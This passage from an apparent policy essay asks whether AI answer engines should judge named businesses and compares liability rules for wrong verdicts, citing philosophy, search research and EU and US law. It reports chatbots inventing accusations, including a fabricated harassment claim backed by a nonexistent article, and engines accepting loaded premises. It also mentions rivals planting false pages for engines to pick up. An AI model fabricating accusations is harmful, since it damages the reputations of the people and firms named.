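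American credit reporting rules have a useful safeguard: the agency must tell the supplier of an item when someone disputes it. An answer engine could do the same when it has a named source. If Harrow's owner claims that the 41 complaints are invented, the provider can forward his claim to the Eastmere Gazette, and the reporter can send back the consumer office's figures. If he objects only to the word "unreliable", he gets his 100-word statement, and the complaints stay in the answer.

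## Should answer engines judge at all, and who should pay for their errors?

A provider could avoid disputes over words like "unreliable" by making its engine refuse to use them. A customer who asked whether Harrow Freight is a scam would then get links and have to decide for herself. If engines keep judging, some of their verdicts will be wrong, and somebody will have to bear the loss.

### The case against judging

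In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the philosopher Robert Brandom describes an assertion as a commitment to justify what one says if challenged, which also allows others to repeat it on the speaker's authority. Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) argues that a person who tells us something takes responsibility for its truth, whereas we can learn from a photograph without trusting anybody. On both accounts, the Gazette's reporter owes Harrow's owner reasons if she calls his firm unreliable. An answer engine will produce reasons if he asks, but they may have played no part in its verdict.

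We trust thermometers because people have checked them against a standard. Verdicts have no such standard, which weakens a provider's defense that its engine asserts nothing and that users should read its answers as they read a thermometer. The answers are also worded as assertions. *Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022) criticizes Google's early plans for conversational search partly because a system that gives an answer instead of pointers to where to look suggests that the matter is settled. The paper also claims that language models do no reasoning, which later models have disproved, but its point about finality doesn't depend on that.

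It may also be that nobody is responsible for the verdict. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). The maker of a learning machine can't predict what it will do, so blaming the maker seems unfair, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Daniel Tigard replies in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that blame is only one kind of responsibility, and that we can still demand explanations and repairs. Tigard's reply seems right for answer engines. A dog owner can't predict whom the dog will bite, but we expect the owner to pay the doctor. Similarly, Google can predict that Overviews will misjudge some firms every day, even though it can't predict that one will call Harrow Freight a scam.

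Schneier and Sanders describe a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount, and the airline later argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The passenger won. The airline could correct that error by paying the discount, but a provider can't correct a verdict the same way, because retracting "scam" doesn't bring back the customers who read it. The objection is therefore weaker against a provider that accepts responsibility and pays for the damage than against one that does neither.

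A mistake can do more harm when many people rely on the same system. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that one employer's arbitrary rejection does limited harm because the applicant can try elsewhere, but if every employer uses the same software, one arbitrary rule can shut her out everywhere. Older evidence suggests that search also narrows what people hear. In *Comparing the diversity of information by word-of-mouth vs. web spread* (2016), one group answered questions such as "best restaurant in NY" using only Google, while another could only ask friends. The friends' answers were much more varied. But variety is more useful for choosing restaurants than for judging fraud. If twenty friends give different accounts of whether a courier stole a parcel, most of them are wrong. An easy way to correct a shared mistake is a better remedy than variety,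 and an engine could offer that more readily than twenty separate friends, who could not.

The last objection, that the subject has no say, is true, but refusing to judge would not help much. Harrow's owner has no say over the order of ten search links either. If he wants to be heard, an answer that includes his reply serves him better than a list with the angriest forum post at the top.

### The case for judging

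Search researchers began this debate before ChatGPT. In a talk summarized in *Conversational Search* (2020), Martin Potthast described the dilemma of the direct answer. Users gain speed and convenience, but they risk errors and consider fewer possibilities before deciding. A voice assistant usually doesn't reveal that there are other answers. *The dilemma of the direct answer* (2021), by Potthast, Matthias Hagen and Benno Stein, develops the argument and maintains that the drawbacks are greater than they first appear, for developers as well as users.

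Shah and Bender give the example of a tenant who asks, "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The relevant pages come from local governments, religious and secular charities, and predatory organizations, and a written answer would merge some of them and hide the range. But the example also supports letting answer engines judge, because a list of links puts the predatory organization next to the charity, and a frightened tenant may not see the difference. The most useful thing she could read is that one of these organizations exploits people in her position, and telling her so means judging a named organization. Shah and Bender themselves find it insufficient that search engines show fringe material beside credible sources. They want tools that help people tell sources apart, but a tool that marked the organization as predatory would also be judging it.

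A list of links also leaves the most work to the people least able to do it. Sobha and Hauff cite earlier findings that low literacy strongly affects how well people do in web search. Shah and Bender answer that the same people may misread a confident paragraph, and that search should help them get better at judging information. That is a good long-term aim, but the tenant may have to reply to her landlord by Friday. A more serious problem for the argument against lists of links is that people in Agarwal and Sen's experiment were just as satisfied without Overviews, though they were probably not the people who struggle most with search.

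User studies suggest that many readers want more than a bare verdict or a bare list. *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024) observed 21 people using three answer engines. All 21 found the answers short on detail, 19 found them one-sided when the question contained an opinion, and 16 found the language overconfident. *Search Plurality* (2025) proposes showing results from several angles, such as news, activism and blogs, but acknowledges that short answers may suit some situations better and that users would have to learn the new layout. In *ConSearcher* (2026), five participants said that an AI agent's concise answers lacked other perspectives, and the researchers propose presenting information from the standpoints of different community members. That could work well for planning a family trip, but it would be risky for judging a courier's honesty, because a simulated customer's complaint about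 Harrow Freight would be made up.

Refusing to judge also protects bad firms. If an engine answers "Is this courier a scam?" with only links, a fraudster who has published ten flattering pages gains the most. Refusing only to criticize causes a subtler problem. Suppose there are 100 honest couriers and 10 fraudulent ones, and a cautious provider lets its engine praise firms but never criticize them. The engine praises 90 of the honest couriers and shows only links for the other 20 firms. Half of those 20 are frauds, compared with one in eleven overall. Users who notice the pattern will treat a lack of praise as an accusation, and the ten honest firms without praise will have no statement to contest.

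On balance, the objections are strong against a one-word verdict such as "dubious" but much weaker against an answer that gives its reasons and includes the subject's reply. But even a careful engine will sometimes harm an honest firm, so its right to judge depends partly on who pays for the harm.

### Five liability rules

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should usually place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. When an answer engine makes an accusation that no web page contains, that is plainly the engine's provider. Lawmakers could still choose among at least five rules.

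Under full publisher liability, the provider is liable for every sentence as if its own staff had written it. Schneier and Sanders defend this rule, arguing that a company would be liable for summaries by human writers it hired, so excusing software would reward it for replacing them. Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that American courts should impose such responsibility. But treating Google as a newspaper would help an English claimant more than an American one. It would do little for Robby Starbuck, because the actual malice rule also protects American newspapers.

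Under liability after notice, the provider pays only if it fails to act on a complaint. German courts apply a version of this rule to ordinary search results, and Eugene Volokh proposes one for language models. A safe harbour would protect providers that meet published standards, for example by comparing every claim with its cited page and answering complaints within a deadline. Senator Cynthia Lummis's proposed RISE Act (2025) would similarly shield developers of AI tools used by doctors, lawyers and other professionals, if the developers publish certain documents about their models. Under product liability, the provider pays if the engine was defective. Immunity leaves the whole loss with the person or company judged. The lawyer Jess Miers argued in 2023 that Section 230 should protect generative AI because its output derives from other people's information and users' prompts.

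| Rule | Who bears the loss from a wrong verdict | Likely response of the provider | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publisher liability | The provider | Checks more, charges more or stops answering | Schneier and Sanders, Bhardwaj |
| Liability after notice | The subject until the complaint, then the provider | Deletes what people complain about, true or false | Volokh, German courts for search results |
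| Safe harbour | The subject, if the provider met the standards | Meets the standards and does little more | Lummis, for professional tools |
| Product liability | The provider, for the kinds of damage the law covers | Tests its design | Volokh, who borrows its design test |
| Immunity | The subject | Checks only as much as users demand | Miers |

Some of these rules work badly for evaluations. Full liability and liability after notice both require showing that a verdict is wrong, which nobody can do for a verdict like "unreliable". A safe harbour avoids this problem because the court only has to decide whether the provider followed the standards.

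### The cost of silence

A provider that fears lawsuits may stop giving candid answers, and its users then lose true warnings along with false ones. American courts call this a chilling effect. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. A bookseller facing that penalty would sell only books he had inspected, and the public would lose lawful books too.

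The effect is strong for answer engines because the provider collects so little of the benefit. Suppose, as an invented example, that an engine warns users about 100 couriers in a month, and 95 of the warnings are right. Each warning reaches 1,000 users, who bring in 2p each, so the provider earns £2,000. Each right warning saves its users a combined £400, or £38,000 across all 95. Each wrong one costs an honest courier £2,000, or £10,000 across all five. For £1,000 the provider could check all 100 warnings, which would remove four of the five wrong ones and none of the right ones.

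Under full liability, if every wronged courier sued and won, the provider would pay £1,000 for checking and £2,000 for the remaining error. That is more than it earns, so it would stop warning anyone. The table compares the outcomes, where "net gain" means what users save, minus what couriers lose and what checking costs.

| Rule | What the provider does | Couriers' uncompensated losses | Net gain |
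|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability, every wronged courier sues | Stops warning | £0 | £0 |
| Full liability, and the provider earns £3,500 | Warns and checks | £0 | £35,000 |
| Full liability, one wronged courier in ten sues | Warns without checking | £9,000 | £28,000 |
| Liability after notice | Warns, and deletes after any complaint | £5,000 | £23,500 |
| Safe harbour for providers that check | Warns and checks | £2,000 | £35,000 |
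| Immunity | Warns without checking | £10,000 | £28,000 |

The notice row assumes that complaints arrive after half the effect has occurred, and that half of the rightly criticized couriers also complain. If the provider investigated every complaint and kept the true warnings, the net gain would be £33,000 minus the cost of investigating.

Full liability gives both the worst and the best result in the table, depending on what the provider earns. In the first row, the provider falls £1,000 short of breaking even, or 1p for each of the 100,000 answers. Schneier and Sanders accept that liability could make many uses of AI unprofitable. A provider might avoid the loss by charging a little more, but users who are used to free answers might not pay even a penny. Most wronged firms never sue, so a rule that is strict on paper can still leave a provider with no reason to check its answers, as in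 the third row.

The couriers in the model are also all alike. A real provider would first drop the warnings most likely to bring a lawsuit. Those are the warnings about subjects with money and lawyers, so fear of lawsuits would protect rich fraudsters more than poor ones.

A safe harbour does well here only because the standard requires a check that works, and providers would try to influence the standards. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to shape state chatbot laws so that the rules exempt some of their key products. A safe harbour written that way would give providers something close to immunity. Even with a check that works, a safe harbour leaves the courier harmed by the fifth wrong warning with a £2,000 loss. Making providers compensate that courier through a fund would cost them the same £2,000 as liability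 and could drive them out of the market just as easily, unless users or taxpayers contributed.

### The European directives

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Manufacturers must pay for damage from a defective product even if they were not at fault. Software counts as a product, including AI systems that people use online or for free.

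The directive does not cover reputation. The adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), covers only death or personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used professionally. Only natural persons can claim, so Harrow Freight has no rights under it. A recital, an explanatory passage before the articles, states that pure economic loss does not by itself trigger liability, so a customer who lost money by trusting a favorable answer about a dishonest courier cannot claim either.

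The Gazette's reporter could claim only if the answer made her ill. If an engine invented a bribe and she developed medically certified depression, the directive would cover the illness and the income she lost because of it, but not the loss of her job because her editor believed the answer. She would also have to show that the engine was defective. The recitals exclude information from the definition of a product, and in 2021 the EU Court of Justice held that a newspaper with a dangerously wrong health tip was not a defective product. A provider would argue that an answer is information in the same sense. She could reply that the defect lies in the software that wrote it. A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) supports her, because it holds manufacturers liable for harm caused by a product's unexpected behavior if they designed the product to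 be able to develop such behavior. Another recital states that warnings can't make a defective product safe, so a notice that AI makes mistakes would not defeat her claim.

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have reached further, covering "any type of damage and any type of victim", including companies. The Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) contrast it with product liability because it extended to any damage that national law recognizes. Harrow Freight could therefore have relied on it to claim for a loss of reputation.

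A claimant would not have gained much from the proposed AI Liability Directive. The proposal would have made it easier to prove that a defendant's fault had influenced an AI system's output, but the claimant would still have had to prove the fault. The Commission chose not to reverse the burden of proof because it feared that higher liability risks would hamper innovation. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence only about high-risk systems, and a general answer engine is usually not one. The Commission planned to consider strict liability and compulsory insurance later.

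The proposal never reached that stage. In February 2025 the Commission said it would probably withdraw it because it foresaw no agreement (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). The Official Journal published the withdrawal on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). A firm that an answer engine misjudges still depends on national law, such as the German rules that the Munich publishers used.

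### American bills

In December 2025 ten U.S. senators, five from each party, introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which would repeal Section 230. The repeal would take effect two years after enactment, according to Senator Durbin's office (*Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies*, 2025). In 2026 the bill was still waiting for the Senate Commerce Committee to consider it, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee press release. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

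Repeal would remove one defense without creating a new claim. The protection of opinion and the actual malice rule would remain, because they come from the Constitution. Repeal would also affect many platforms besides answer engines. The Washington Times (2026) reported warnings that platforms would either censor too much or give up moderation. The forum that hosts the complaint about Harrow's lost parcel might delete it, leaving an answer engine with less evidence, good or bad, for its verdict.

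Other proposals would make it easier to sue AI companies. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. A House Democrat has drafted a bill to help people harmed by AI sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. In September 2026, Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Their draft would also override state AI laws. Defamation law is mostly state law, but it would probably survive because it isn't specific to AI. A broadly worded override could, however, invalidate a state law written for answer engines.

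Suing under a different legal theory may not help someone whose only injury is to their reputation. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to let a well-known preacher avoid the actual malice rule by suing over a parody for emotional distress. An American court would probably treat a product liability claim over a damaging sentence the same way, unless it decided that generated text is not speech.

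The bills closest to passing concern children. A Senate committee has approved four proposals on addictive design and AI chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. In November, senators still hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defense bill, Mollenkamp reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026). Rules for protecting minors would not give a courier or an adult journalist a claim.

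### Users, republishers and sources

Users as well as providers can contribute to a wrong verdict. A user who asks "Why does Harrow Freight cheat its customers?" has already assumed that it does, and engines often go along with such assumptions, as most participants in *Search Engines in an AI Era* saw. Shah and Bender point out that answering such a question without challenging its premise means accepting the premise. Google did this in 2021 when it answered "What is the ugliest language in India?" with Kannada, which about 40 million people speak.

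The user bears little blame, though. Asking a question in private is not an accusation, and worried customers naturally ask suspicious questions. A provider knows this and can design for it. The Product Liability Directive takes a similar approach to physical harm. Judges must consider foreseeable use, including misuse that is not unreasonable, and only the victim's own fault, not a third party's conduct, can reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. By analogy, a customer's loaded question should not reduce what a provider owes Harrow Freight, but a question from the firm's owner might if it provoked the answer.

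Someone who posts the answer publicly has a much larger share of the responsibility. In most countries, posting "ChatGPT says Harrow Freight is a scam" counts as publishing the accusation again. Germany's constitutional court established an exception in 1991 for private individuals, who may generally repeat uncontradicted press reports on matters they can't check. A court would have reason not to extend this exception to people who repeat answer engines, since the exception relies on journalists having checked the story first.

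In American law, Section 230 protects users as well as providers when someone else supplied the information. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), California's highest court applied it to a woman who had reposted another person's article. If OpenAI counts as the creator of ChatGPT's answer, OpenAI loses this protection, but a person who spreads the answer to thousands of followers may be protected. Oddly, Harrow would then have to recover the whole loss from OpenAI, including the part that the poster caused.

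Professional republishers have less excuse for repeating an engine's errors. Browning recalls that in May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer printed an AI-generated summer reading list on which only five of the fifteen books existed. A newspaper that printed an engine's list of dubious couriers would be responsible for it, regardless of the provider's own liability. A company that drops a supplier because of a generated score it never checked should also be responsible, although the supplier usually has no legal claim against it.

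If the Gazette misprints 4 complaints as 41 and an answer engine repeats the number, the newspaper and the engine's provider need a way to share the loss. The Product Liability Directive has a workable model, in which the victim can recover the full amount from any of the liable companies, which then settle the shares among themselves. Harrow would not have to work out whether readers had seen the number in the Gazette or in an answer. But this rule would be harsh on a forum user who wrote an exaggerated complaint for fifty readers that an engine then showed to fifty thousand. The user should be responsible for the falsehood, but the provider should be responsible for spreading it to the extra readers.

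Sometimes there is no source to share the loss. Browning describes how ChatGPT accused the law professor Jonathan Turley of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. In other cases, the source is a false page planted by a rival courier. The rival should pay first, but Harrow may never find out who wrote the page. Under the directive, a manufacturer can still be liable when an attacker exploits a weakness in its software, and the same reasoning suits an engine that accepts planted pages. The provider can add defenses against such pages, while Harrow's owner cannot control how the engine picks its sources.
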